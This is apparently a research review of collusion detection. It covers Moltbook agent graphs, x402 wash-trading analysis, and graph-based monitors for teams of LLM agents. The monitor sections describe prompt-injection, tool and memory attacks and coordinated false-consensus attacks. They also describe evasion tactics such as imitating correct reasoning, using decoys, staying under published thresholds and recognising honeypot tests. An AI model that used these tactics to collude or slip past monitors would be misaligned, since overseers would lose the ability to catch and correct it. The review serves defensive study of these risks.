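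Operators on Moltbook may adapt their tactics. Li reports that after 5 February the four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%, the 12-second gaps disappeared, and new prolific accounts appeared with different timing. Li interprets this as a change of tactics, like those bot operators make in response to detectors on human platforms. However, nearly all of the four accounts' activity took place on a single day, and Li does not establish that the same operator ran the later accounts.

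Better labels would need private information, because human reviewers who saw only the public posts would be guessing. Moltbook's owner could compare login records and individual votes, much as METR used agents' transcripts to reconstruct who had read which message. Researchers could also run colluding agents on a copy of the forum. They would then know which agents had colluded, but the labels would cover only the kinds of collusion they had thought to include.

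### Testing on a changing platform

Even with correct labels, a developer could badly overestimate a detector by testing it on a random share of the data. A random split that keeps 80% for training would put about 1,930 of the 2,411 identical posts in the training set and 480 in the test set. Catching all 480 would show only that the detector could recognise a campaign it was trained on. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that random splits leak information about time and community in this way. They favour training on earlier periods and testing on later ones, and testing on submolts absent from training.

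The dates of a detector's training and test data matter because Moltbook kept changing its rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instructions with what agents did. On 5 February the site told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours, and the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% as the number of new posts rose sharply. Three days later, limits on new agents cut their average number of first-day actions from 33 to 4. A detector trained in the first week would have learned a normal level of newcomer activity that no longer applied in the second. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets would hide this problem, because the training set would contain examples from before and after each change.

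A test on later data is more realistic, but it covers only changes that actually happened. The recorded agents were not responding to the new detector, so the test cannot measure how well the detector would work once colluders had learned about it.

### Baselines from human networks

An operator without reliable labels could look for unusual behaviour instead, but human platforms are a poor guide to what is usual on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3% of links between agents on Moltbook went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Other studies of the site put the figure between about 1% and 4%. A monitor calibrated on people might treat one-way contact as a sign of automation and flag almost every agent. It might also miss pairs that are unusual for Moltbook, such as two agents in MoltGraph that replied to each other 137 and 123 times, though even that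 exchange could be innocent.

Agents on Moltbook also form tighter clusters than people do. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) report this difference for nearly all the human networks they used for comparison, although the number of links on Moltbook is about what one would expect for a human network of the same size. They caution that the usual interpretations of clustering and reciprocity may not apply to agents. A tight group found by dense-group search is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than it would be among people.

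Some of the clustering in MoltGraph's agent graph comes from how the graph is built. Every pair of agents in an episode is linked, so an episode with nine agents creates 84 triangles regardless of what the agents were doing.

Price and colleagues found one especially tight cluster of 14 accounts, all promoting the cryptocurrency Nano. The graph would look the same whether one person ran them all or several enthusiasts set up agents with the same interest.

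De Marzo and colleagues find some of the same patterns among agents as among people. A few agents produce much of the activity, and attention to posts fades over time. However, upvotes grow more slowly than the size of a discussion. An operator would therefore have to check each baseline separately, and again whenever the site changed its instructions.

### Accounts and the people behind them

A node in these graphs is an account, which may not be an independent agent. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites this as evidence of fabricated identities. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of them to exactly one, and concluded that there were no bot farms. The two counts cover different sets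 of agents, so both could be right. But the one-to-one links don't rule out bot farms, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of those linked to agents had neither a profile picture nor a biography.

People can also act through their agents. According to *When Agents Talk*, people can post through an agent's account with their own program, and owners write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules. Li tried to measure human influence from timing, assuming that an agent left alone posts at regular intervals and a person disrupts that pattern. By this test, 15.3% of agents with at least five posts looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. Li had no ground truth for this either, and irregular timing is not a reliable sign of a person. Of the 100 most active long-lasting agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 99 were irregular, and many acted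 at intervals of less than a minute.

If one person directs 136 accounts, an alarm has detected a single party's Sybil accounts, not 136 agents that agreed to collude. The difference may not matter to a platform that wants to stop manipulation, but because of it, MoltGraph's episodes cannot be used to estimate how often AI agents collude on their own initiative.

The labels for agents depend on repeated participation, but Price and colleagues found that the median account's first and last recorded actions were only 2.48 minutes apart. An operator who uses each account once and discards it never builds up the repeated links that would reveal the group. Merging accounts with the same owner would restore those links, but public data does not reliably identify the owner.

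## Self-dealing in AI agent payments over x402

On Moltbook, outsiders usually cannot tell which accounts share an owner. Payments can leave better evidence, because a wallet must receive money before it can spend any. In July 2026, Ling and colleagues used this evidence to estimate how many x402 payments operators made to themselves. This is called wash trading when traders do it to make a market look busier than it is.

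### How an x402 payment works

x402 lets software pay for each request it makes to a website. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. As Coinbase's *How x402 works* describes the process, the server answers the request with a price and a payment address. The agent signs an authorisation for one cent and repeats the request. A facilitator, a company that handles payments for the seller, checks the authorisation. Once the server has done the work, the facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, and the agent gets its forecast. The facilitator also pays the blockchain's transaction fee. Nearly all the money moves as USDC, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar.

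Each payment settled this way leaves a public record of who paid whom, how much and when, so the transaction graph is unusually complete. Ling and colleagues could examine all the payments, whereas MoltGraph covered only part of Moltbook's activity.

The graph still has gaps because the blockchain doesn't record what the buyer requested or whether the seller delivered it. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the blockchain doesn't even distinguish x402 payments from other USDC transfers authorised in the same way.

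Some x402 payments never appear individually in the public payment graph. Circle, the company behind USDC, offers a service that collects signed payments privately and posts only the net changes in balances. If two agents pay each other a dollar, the net change is zero, so both payments could be missing from the graph. Circle would still have records of them that outside analysts lack.

### From payments to clusters

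Ling and colleagues counted only USDC transfers that went through one of 30 known x402 facilitators. Over 280 days from 17 September 2025, the Base blockchain recorded 140.3 million USDC transfers of the right type, worth $772 million. The filter left 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, removing less than 3% of the transfers but 94% of the value.

Ling and colleagues then identified the true payer of each transaction from the signed authorisation, because the blockchain lists the facilitator that submits the payment as the sender. A graph built from senders would show a few facilitators buying almost everything and would connect thousands of unrelated customers through them. Using the signed authorisations, they found 491,587 paying addresses and 116,781 receiving addresses.

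Payments alone don't show whether a seller's customers are independent. A shop with 300 customers and an operator with 300 wallets can produce the same star-shaped graph. The researchers therefore built what they call a value-flow graph, which also includes the funding that wallets received and the money that sellers sent onwards.

Next they grouped wallets into clusters, mainly by looking for a common funder. A common funder counted as a link only when nearly all of its transfers went to one seller and the wallets that pay that seller. They never linked wallets through exchanges or similar hubs, which send money to many unrelated customers. They also linked wallets whose addresses share a pattern of characters too unlikely to be a coincidence.

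Many familiar signs of wash trading are less useful here. An honest agent that buys the same data every minute also makes identical payments at regular intervals, day and night. Ling and colleagues therefore relied mainly on whether money left the cluster, and sorted the payments into three categories:

| Category | What the graph shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money leaves the cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% |
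| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Almost all the fictitious payments were easy to find. Wallets paying themselves accounted for 20.13% of all payments, and these can be detected just by checking whether the payer and recipient are the same. Three wallets made nearly all of these payments in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. Only about 1% of all payments came from the four clusters that sent no money to outside wallets.

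The common-funder rule matters far more for the internal payments. In the largest internal cluster, which belongs to the operator lnpay, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address. That address received $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the wallets' original funder. The remaining $6,917 went elsewhere, so Ling and colleagues did not call the payments fictitious. If that was the operator's whole cost, each dollar covered about 4,600 payments, so adding edges to a transaction graph is very cheap.

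Grouping wallets by operator also makes the market look more concentrated. The 112 busiest wallets made just over half of all payments, but three operators accounted for the same share. A search for dense groups would have missed these operators because their wallets mostly paid a central address rather than one another.

Wallets that share a funder could still be independent, so Ling and colleagues looked for further evidence, such as money returning to the funder or many wallets starting on the same day. The three largest internal clusters all showed such evidence. If every internal cluster without it were independent, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 84.98% to 72.38%.

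### Ten wallets and one seller

For example, a funder might send $10 to each of ten wallets, and each wallet might make 1,000 one-cent payments to the same seller, who then returns the full $100 to the funder. The method can prove that all 10,000 payments in this graph are fictitious, because no outsider has received anything. Repeating the cycle 100 times would produce a million payments with the same $100.

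If the seller instead returns $99 and sends $1 to someone else, all 10,000 payments become internal, even though almost nothing has changed. The graph still connects the buyers to the seller, but we can no longer use it to prove that the payments had no purpose outside the cluster.

An honest company could end up in the same category. It might give ten agents $10 each to buy data from an independent seller, which keeps the $100. If the company funds no other wallets and the agents buy nothing else, the common-funder rule could put the seller in the company's cluster. The fact that no money returns to the company would be a reason to doubt that the seller belongs there.

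The method fails differently when the common funder is not visible. Suppose the owner funds each wallet with a separate withdrawal from an exchange, and the seller deposits its $100 at an exchange. The graph looks as if ten unrelated exchange customers bought something from a seller who cashed out, so all 10,000 payments are unattributed. Linking everyone who used the exchange would catch the owner but also link the owner to thousands of strangers. The exchange may know who made the withdrawals, but that information isn't on the public ledger.

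This gap occurs in practice. Forkast describes wash traders in NFTs, a type of digital collectible, who use new wallets funded from exchanges. The three wallets behind most of the fictitious x402 payments were also first funded from exchanges, and the common-funder rule did not link them to anyone. Ling and colleagues caught them because each wallet paid itself. If the wallets had paid one another instead, and no other evidence had linked them, their 27 million payments would probably have been unattributed.

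### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Ling and colleagues estimate that between $187,861 and $20.3 million of the $44.1 million was independent trade. The upper figure includes everything they could not prove fictitious, which is $7.4 million of internal payments and $12.8 million of unattributed ones. The lower figure includes only unattributed payments to sellers listed in a public catalogue run by Coinbase.

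The graph cannot lower the upper figure because it doesn't record what happened outside the blockchain. An internal cluster might be one operator inflating its numbers, or a company that manages wallets for real customers and moves their money between its own accounts. Raising the lower figure would require identifying the recipients of the other $12.6 million in unattributed payments. Those recipients could be private services, ordinary wallets or more addresses belonging to the payers.

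Even the lower figure could overstate independent trade. If the seller in the example joined the catalogue and the seller's owner funded the ten wallets through an exchange, the seller's $100 would count as independent. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that finding no link between a buyer and a seller does not prove that they are unrelated. The graph therefore cannot strictly prove that any of the trade is independent.

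Ling and colleagues also tried to judge unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers, and models trained on their labels flagged 87.82% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as resembling manufactured traffic. But the labellers saw only summaries of behaviour and may have mistaken honest automation for fake demand. The models would then have learned the same mistake. The researchers left this result out of their estimates.

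Time of day looks more promising. Payers of advertised services were usually busier at some hours than others, while payers in the fictitious category were active almost evenly around the clock. This difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.85. However, an honest agent may also run all night, and an operator could easily program its wallets to make payments only during business hours.

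### What self-dealing shows about collusion

Wash trading by one operator is not collusion between agents, and neither is one person running many Moltbook accounts. The wash trading may not involve AI agents at all, because an ordinary script can make the payments. Hodge estimates that only 0.6% to 7.5% of the x402 commerce left after basic screening appears to come from agents. Ling and colleagues' study therefore provides much more evidence about finding Sybil accounts than about finding separate agents that conspire.

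Common-funder clustering is poorly suited to detecting collusion between independently run agents. Suppose a company's purchasing agent secretly agrees to overpay another company's sales agent in exchange for a discount on a later sale. The agents have different funders, and no money has to return to its source, so the graph would show two ordinary sales. Detecting the collusion would require knowing what the goods were worth or what the agents had said to each other.

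The operators may also have had little reason to hide. Public rankings list x402 services by their number of payments, so a high count is good publicity. Some of the largest operators advertised their receiving addresses under their own web domains. A method that finds such operators could still miss most of those who try to avoid detection. Ling and colleagues had no ground truth to calculate recall, and did not test the method against operators who adapt to it.

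Charging for payments might deter some self-dealing without detecting it. Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging on 1 January 2026, and the daily number of payments then had its largest sustained fall. Several large operators also wound down that month, so Ling and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the fee. At Coinbase's usual fee of a tenth of a cent, 31.6 million payments would cost about $31,600. That could deter someone who only wants to climb a ranking, but probably not agents colluding over something worth millions.

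### Secret rules and outside checks

Hodge's published screens show why some analysts prefer to keep theirs secret. One screen removes sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. The seller in the example has exactly ten, so it would pass, and an operator who had read the rule would know to create at least ten buyer wallets.

According to the research firm Four Pillars, Artemis, a data company that separates "real" x402 payments from "gamed" ones, does not publish its detailed rules because operators could use them to evade detection. The general approach is public. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* describes a filter that flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass money in circles. The filter reduced one 30-day total from about $3 million to $1.6 million.

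Secrecy around Artemis's filter makes its results hard to interpret. Over 91 days from November 2025, Artemis classified an average of 63.94% of payments as gamed. The share later fell from a peak of about 90% to below 10%. Four Pillars takes this as a sign of a maturing market, but the share would also fall if operators had learned to evade the filter.

During a surge on the Polygon blockchain in January 2026, Artemis counted about 2.2 million real payments in two weeks. Four Pillars examined the traffic and found that 30 new wallets had made 91.8% of the payments, almost all of them for one cent to the same address. Artemis had apparently accepted most of these payments as real. Four Pillars could not determine whether they came from a large test of a working service or from an attempt to inflate the numbers.

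The recipient was the platform AIsa. Ling and colleagues cite an lnpay product page titled "AIsa Payment Gateway", so the same business may be connected to the largest internal cluster on Base. Similar traffic may therefore have counted as real under one method and internal under the other. Both labels could be defensible, since an internal payment may still serve a real customer, but outsiders cannot check how Artemis decided.

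The disagreement probably extends well beyond this case. Visa reports that, as of April 2026, 109.6 million payments remained across several blockchains after Artemis removed wash trading and tests. Ling and colleagues left 20.5 million payments on Base unattributed and counted 49.5 million on Solana, another blockchain, through June. Even if every Solana payment was real, the total is only 70 million. Based on Hodge's total for Base, Solana and Polygon, Polygon could add only about 13 million more. Unless the underlying counts differ greatly, Artemis must have accepted tens of millions of payments that Ling and colleagues classified as fictitious or internal.

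NFT markets had a similar dispute. CryptoSlam, a sales tracker, changed its filter and removed about half of the sales revenue linked to the marketplace Blur. Unchained reports that Blur objected that the filter was secret and recommended a public dashboard instead. Blur had an interest in a higher sales figure, but outsiders could not check whether its complaint was justified.

*NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum* (Alsie L., 2022) sets out the rules behind that dashboard. One rule flags a sale if the buyer and seller first received money from the same wallet, but excludes roughly 500 exchange addresses. A wash trader who reads the rule can see that wallets funded through those exchanges may escape detection. In *Wash Filter Methodology* (2026), x402watch also publishes its thresholds, lets operators dispute their labels, and discloses that its own common-funder test does not work yet.

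Keeping thresholds secret helps most when colluders could easily meet them, as with a minimum number of buyers. Secrecy does less to protect the common-funder test, which is already well known. It may also become less effective if the scores are public, because an operator can make a small batch of payments and see whether the total counted as real rises.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general method and its error rates but keep the exact thresholds private. Independent testers could then run the secret rules on payments whose owners they know, including payments designed to avoid detection. These outside checks matter more when an alarm can get an agent excluded or drive away a seller's customers than when it only starts a closer review. No published study appears to have compared how quickly wash traders get around public and secret filters, so it is unknown how much protection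 secrecy adds.

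## Graph detectors for small teams of language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have built several graph detectors for small teams of language-model agents, typically eight agents that discuss a question over a few rounds of messages. In these laboratory tests, researchers choose the attackers themselves, so they have the ground truth that studies of live networks lack. With x402 payments, for example, outsiders often could not tell which wallets were working together. However, the teams are far smaller than Moltbook, which has roughly 185,000 active agents, and most of the attackers in the tests are corrupted individually and do not plan together.

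### How the detectors work

Many later detectors build on G-Safeguard, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each agent is a node, and an edge means that one agent reads another's answers. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A graph neural network (GNN) trained on labelled examples of attacked and normal agents then estimates whether each agent is malicious. If it flags an agent, the system cuts that agent's edges so the other agents no longer read its answers.

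The edges in these graphs carry less information than those on Moltbook or x402, where an edge shows whom an agent dealt with out of thousands of possible contacts. The researchers fix the channels in advance, as a chain, a tree, a star or a random network, so a detector cannot identify colluders by unusual contacts. The evidence is in the agents' answers, and the graph mostly determines which answers the detector compares.

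G-Safeguard needs examples of attacks to learn from. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a detector on normal conversations alone. It describes each agent by three embeddings: its own, an average of its neighbours' and the average of the whole team's. To create something to detect, the researchers add random noise to some of the agents' embeddings. They then train a network to place normal agents close together and the altered ones far away. In use, the suspicion score of agent $i$ is

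$$s(v_i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the network's description of agent $i$, and sim is a measure of similarity that equals 1 when two descriptions point in the same direction. An agent is therefore suspicious if it differs from its team.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, a detector that scores individual words and word fragments as well as whole answers. An attack may take up only a few words of an otherwise ordinary answer, and an embedding of the whole answer can obscure them. XG-Guard compares both levels with the theme of the conversation, which is an average over the team. The word scores also show a reviewer what raised the alarm, although they sometimes highlight punctuation.

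*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) represents the conversation as a temporal graph, in which each agent is a new node in every round and edges run from one round to the next. A model learns to compress the conversation and then reconstruct its answers and edges. Whatever it reconstructs badly counts as anomalous, and the system removes the agent with the highest anomaly score before the next round. The model keeps training on the conversation it is monitoring, so if it misses an attacker early on, it could learn to treat that attacker's behavior as normal.

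SentinelAgent, the monitor by He and colleagues described in the first section, relies on a language model's judgement instead of a trained GNN. It assesses edges separately from nodes, so it could in principle flag an exchange between two agents that each look normal. It also has a separate level of analysis for failures in which no single agent is at fault, which is where collusion would belong.

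The detectors above act on answers that agents have already written. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a message before the receiving agent acts on it. A GNN estimates how the message would change the state of each agent and of the whole team, and a second network, trained on normal runs, reconstructs the result. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set from normal runs, the system blocks the message or prompts the sender to rewrite it.

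| Detector | Training data | What raises the score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Labelled attacks and normal agents | Resemblance to known attackers | Cut the agent's edges |
| BlindGuard | Normal conversations with added noise | Difference from the rest of the team | Cut the agent's edges |
| XG-Guard | Normal conversations | Difference from the theme, by answer and by word | Cut the agent's edges |
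| GUARDIAN | The conversation it is monitoring | Answers or edges that are hard to reconstruct | Remove the agent |
| SAIGuard | Normal conversations | A predicted effect that is hard to reconstruct | Block or rewrite the message |

### Eight agents, three attackers

In their basic design, the BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard studies attack three of eight agents. A prompt injection changes an agent's instructions so that it argues for a wrong answer. A tool attack misuses an agent's external tools, for instance to steal private data. A memory attack plants false records for the agent to rely on. GUARDIAN's main tests use four agents and either corrupt one of them or interfere with the messages between them. In the GUARDIAN paper, Zhou and colleagues report an average detection rate above 80%.

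Miao and colleagues measure detection by AUROC and damage by the attack success rate, roughly the share of honest agents that give a wrong answer or carry out the attack after three rounds of messages. G-Safeguard's AUROC was between 94% and 100% when it had been trained on the type of attack it faced. BlindGuard, which was trained without examples of attacks, scored between 60% and 94%. In Pan and colleagues' tests, XG-Guard scored between 87% and almost 100%. Two of their results are below 90%, although they write that XG-Guard exceeds 90% in every setting.

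Finding the attackers does not undo all the damage. On commonsense questions in a star-shaped team, prompt injection succeeded against 50% of honest agents without a defence and 19% with G-Safeguard, even though G-Safeguard identified every attacker. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes, and others may come from messages that agents read before the system cut the edges.

These AUROC values need careful reading. Miao and colleagues have every detector flag exactly three agents per team, and the published values suggest that they calculated AUROC from these flags, not from the underlying scores. In that case we can convert it into the number of attackers caught. If a detector misses $m$ of the three attackers, it must also flag $m$ of the five honest agents, so

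$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3-m}{3} + \frac{5-m}{5}\right) = 1 - \frac{4m}{15}$$

An AUROC of 80% then means that the detector catches, on average, 2.25 of the three attackers in each team and cuts off 0.75 honest agents. Flagging agents at random would catch 1.125 attackers.

G-Safeguard did much worse on a type of attack it hadn't been trained on. When Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt injections and tested it on memory attacks, its AUROC averaged 61%, compared with 95% when it was trained on memory attacks. By the same conversion, it caught about 1.5 attackers per team instead of 2.8. BlindGuard caught about 2.1 in the same test. A detector trained on past collusion could face a similar drop when colluders change their method.

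Telling a detector how many attackers to expect also hides the problem of false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 teams of eight agents, and 100 of the teams contain three attackers each. Flagging three agents in every team produces 30,000 alarms, of which at most 300 can be correct. With a detector whose AUROC is 80%, about 225 would be correct, which is less than 1% of the alarms.

A threshold avoids this by letting the number of alarms vary. When Miao and colleagues tried one, the attack success rate was about the same in five of eight settings and 5 to 6 percentage points higher in the other three. They also ran their detector on teams with no attackers and found that accuracy hardly changed, but a single agent could answer most of the test questions alone. Wrongly cutting off the only agent with access to a customer database would probably do more harm.

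SAIGuard also uses a threshold, and its test results look much better. On memory attacks, 98% of the messages it flagged were harmful, and it caught 99% of harmful messages. If three in eight test messages were harmful, as the design suggests, it must also have flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. At these rates, if only one message in a thousand were harmful, about 9% of its alarms would be correct, a share similar to that of the monitor in the first section's example.

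It is also unclear how much the graph contributes. Miao and colleagues scored agents on their raw embeddings, with no trained network and no information about who reads whom. This gave an average AUROC of 70% on prompt injections, compared with 79% for the full detector, and 73% on memory attacks, compared with 75%. Most of the detector's advantage over guessing therefore comes from comparing texts.

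Adding history does not always help either. When the task was to limit the spread of agents' own factual errors, GUARDIAN did better than a version without data from earlier rounds in teams of three and four agents. But teams of seven answered 53% of questions correctly with the version without history and 46% with the full version. The largest team in any of these studies had 80 agents, in a test of SAIGuard, so the studies provide little evidence about networks of thousands.

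### Why G-Safeguard's results differ between studies

Researchers have tested G-Safeguard several times since its release. The table compares attack success rates with no defence and with G-Safeguard, averaged over the four team layouts. All three studies used GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. They are not fully independent, since Miao and Liu worked on all of them.

| Attack | Miao and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
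|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (maths questions) | 11.9% → 5.5% | 15.4% → 7.9% | 19.3% → 9.4% |
| Tool attack | 44.1% → 6.8% | 41.4% → 7.2% | 54.1% → 18.1% |
| Memory attack (open-ended questions) | 22.8% → 3.9% | 22.3% → 4.5% | 51.2% → 39.7% |

G-Safeguard roughly halved the success rate of prompt injection attacks in each study. It cut the success rate of memory attacks by more than three quarters in the first two studies, but by less than a quarter in the third.

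The studies measure success differently. Pan and colleagues count the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. Shi and colleagues define the rate as the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds, but most of their published rates for memory attacks are multiples of 1/320, which would result from counting all eight agents, including the three attackers, on each of 40 questions.

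If Shi and colleagues counted the attackers' own answers, that could explain nearly all of the discrepancy. Three attackers that always repeat the wrong answer produce a rate of 37.5% even if every honest agent resists them. Excluding the attackers from the 39.7% measured with G-Safeguard leaves about 3% of honest agents misled, close to the 4% in the earlier studies. The same correction lowers the undefended rate from 51.2% to about 22%, which also matches those studies. This explanation is an inference and cannot be exact, because the rate with G-Safeguard was 35.2% in chain-shaped teams, so some attackers must have given other answers.

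This affects how to interpret SAIGuard's result of 3.4% on the same attack. G-Safeguard isolates the attackers but leaves them malicious, whereas SAIGuard replaces the harmful prompts it detects, so the attackers may start giving correct answers. If they do, part of SAIGuard's apparent advantage comes from repairing agents rather than from better detection. Repair is useful when an outsider has corrupted an honest agent, but it is less likely to work on an agent that colludes because of its training or its owner's instructions.

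This explanation cannot apply to the tool attacks, because Shi and colleagues count only the non-attacking agents there. The attack was somewhat stronger in their study, but G-Safeguard also stopped a smaller share of it. Because results differ this much between studies that follow the same design, comparing detectors across papers is unwise.

### Attackers that work as a group

Attackers that agree with each other can be harder to find by looking for outliers. BlindGuard's formula averages each agent's similarity to every agent in the team, including a similarity of 1 with itself. Suppose a team has five honest agents and three attackers, and the similarity is 0.9 between two honest agents and 0.3 between an honest agent and an attacker. Each honest agent then averages about 0.69. The attackers average about 0.39 if they each make a different false claim and have a similarity of 0.3 to each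 other, but about 0.54 if they all make the same claim and have a similarity of 0.9. Agreeing halves the gap between them and the honest agents. If five of the eight agents collude in this way, the honest agents become the outliers. Pan and colleagues state that their method assumes a mostly honest team.

The main study of attackers that coordinate is by Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*. They define a group collusive attack as one in which several malicious agents coordinate to mislead the team through social pressure, and distinguish three forms:

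- False consensus, in which the attackers endorse each other's claims to make a wrong answer look widely accepted.
- Targeted suppression, in which they keep criticising one honest agent until the others stop trusting it.
- Group exclusion, in which they support each other and reject whatever anyone else proposes.

In the main tests, two of five agents are attackers. Each knows its partner and can read the public conversation, but neither can see the honest agents' private instructions or alter the record. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the underlying model, two attackers acting independently misled the team on 28% to 32% of questions, depending on the method, while coordinated attackers did so on 43% to 46%. The advantage of coordinating was smaller with Qwen3-235B, where the better of the two independent attacks succeeded on 47% of questions and the coordinated ones on 48% to 54%.

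GroupGuard's graph is closer to those used for fraud, because its edges record behaviour. A language model labels each message as supporting another agent, questioning it or giving information. To detect false consensus, the monitor looks for groups whose members support each other and then scores each group $C$:

$$S(C) = \alpha \cdot S_{\text{loyalty}}(C) + (1-\alpha) \cdot S_{\text{aggression}}(C)$$

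Loyalty is the average strength of support between members, and aggression is the average strength of their criticism of outsiders. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default. If two agents endorse each other with strength 1, their loyalty is 1. If both also criticise the same one of the three outsiders with strength 1, that makes two of the six possible critical links, so their aggression is 0.33 and their total score is 0.67. But two honest agents that agree on the right answer and both correct a mistaken colleague get the same score.

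Tao and colleagues therefore add a second stage. Agents above the threshold have to answer multiple-choice "honeypot" questions designed to make malicious agents reveal themselves. A typical question describes criticism from a colleague and offers responses ranging from thanking the critic to organising others against them. The researchers select the questions by trying them on agents whose roles they know. If an agent fails, the system cuts its outgoing edges.

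The honeypots seem to account for much of the detector's accuracy. On false consensus, the graph stage alone was 63% accurate, and adding the honeypots raised this to 83%. If each agent counts equally, a detector that never flagged anyone would score 60%, because three of the five agents are honest. The pattern of support and criticism alone therefore barely helped to detect this attack.

Tao and colleagues also tested G-Safeguard on the same attacks. GroupGuard had the higher average accuracy in eight of nine combinations of attack and model, but never by more than 2.4 percentage points. GroupGuard's averages ranged from 71% to 88%, and G-Safeguard's from 71% to 86%. Since each average covers 500 questions, most of these differences could be due to chance. G-Safeguard apparently works about as well on small colluding groups as GroupGuard, which was designed for them. But G-Safeguard relies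 partly on reading what the agents write, so it may not work as well on a graph of payments.

False alarms were common in some settings. When the team was writing code and the attackers targeted one colleague, 29% of the agents that GroupGuard flagged were innocent, possibly because some honest agents in these teams had to review code or find gaps in the tests. A reviewer who keeps criticising the same programmer could look much like an attacker trying to discredit that programmer.

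### Attackers that know about the detector

Only BlindGuard's evaluation appears to include an attack designed to evade the detector. Because BlindGuard looks for unusual answers, Miao and colleagues gave the attackers the correct answer and told them to imitate its reasoning while defending the wrong one. The average AUROC was 78.6%, almost the same as the 78.9% for the ordinary attack on the same questions.

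This shows that one obvious disguise did not work, but it is a weak test of adaptation. The researchers wrote the instructions once, and the attackers got no feedback on how suspicious they looked. A more determined opponent could run many conversations, see which answers the detector missed and change its approach. It might find the tactic that Miao and colleagues describe in an example from their error analysis, where an attacker goes unnoticed by staying on topic and adding plausible objections. They concede that carefully disguised attacks may defeat the detector.

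The test also measures only whether attackers rank among the three most suspicious agents. Because the rule always flags three agents, it would not have revealed whether the disguise lowered all the attackers' scores, as can happen with monitors that read a model's internal activity.

The same limitation affects Miao and colleagues' test of a decoy. One of the three attackers wrote something irrelevant so that the detector would flag it, while the others stayed subtle. In star-shaped teams, 36% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 20% with G-Safeguard and 17% with BlindGuard. But the detector had three flags for three attackers, so flagging the decoy still left two for the others. A decoy would be more useful against an operator who investigates only the most suspicious agent in each team, or who stops after finding one culprit.

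Tao and colleagues leave the problem of colluders that disguise their interactions to future work. Such colluders could weaken GroupGuard at both stages. They could endorse each other less openly, and if they recognised the honeypots as tests, they would have little reason to choose the incriminating answers.

### Imitation can look like collusion

A detector may correctly find a cluster of misbehaving agents that did not plan anything together. For example, one agent might get credit for a task by cheating, and several teammates that read its answer might copy the trick. A GNN that treats linked agents as alike could detect them well, since having a cheating neighbour would be a strong warning sign. But as with the shared formats on the German wiki, the cluster would not be evidence of a joint plan. The copying agents might count as colluding under Rose and colleagues' definition, but not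 under the one used here.

Cutting the edges around a cheating agent is a reasonable first response because it could interrupt both imitation and a plot. But penalising the whole cluster as conspirators would misjudge agents that had only copied a neighbour, and replacing them would not help if the new agents saw the same example. In a laboratory, researchers can test for imitation by rerunning an agent without its neighbour's cheat in view. An agent that then behaves honestly was probably influenced by the example, although a colluder waiting for a signal might do the same. Private messages that assign roles or discuss how to avoid detection would be better evidence of a plot.

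Imitation can also undermine BlindGuard and XG-Guard, because enough imitators would turn the honest agents into the outliers, just as a colluding majority would.

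## Fraud rings and the platforms that look for them

Human fraudsters have faced graph-based detectors on live platforms since at least 2010, which provides a much longer record than exists for colluding AI agents. They sell reviews, run fake accounts and launder money, and they lose income when a platform catches them. Fraud rings choose their own structure, whereas the attackers in the laboratory teams mostly followed a researcher's instructions.

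### Fake accounts with few fake friends

Designers of early detectors for social networks assumed that fake accounts, called Sybils, would cluster. They reasoned that an attacker can freely link its Sybils to one another, while real users mostly refuse friend requests from strangers. The Sybils would then form a tight group with few edges to the rest of the network, and an algorithm could find the group by searching for that pattern. Researchers had tested these algorithms only by planting artificial groups of Sybils in real social graphs.

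Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, tested the assumption that fake accounts cluster together on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. They studied 667,723 fake accounts that the company had caught. Only 20% were friends with another fake account. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, but its members had about 73 friendships with real users for every friendship among themselves.

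Most of the friendships between fake accounts were probably accidental. They formed at random points in each account's life, whereas an attacker who wanted a tight group would have linked the accounts to each other before approaching strangers. Yang and colleagues trace these friendships to the attackers' software, which looked for popular users to befriend. Successful fakes became popular themselves, so the software sent them requests too, and fakes accepted almost every request.

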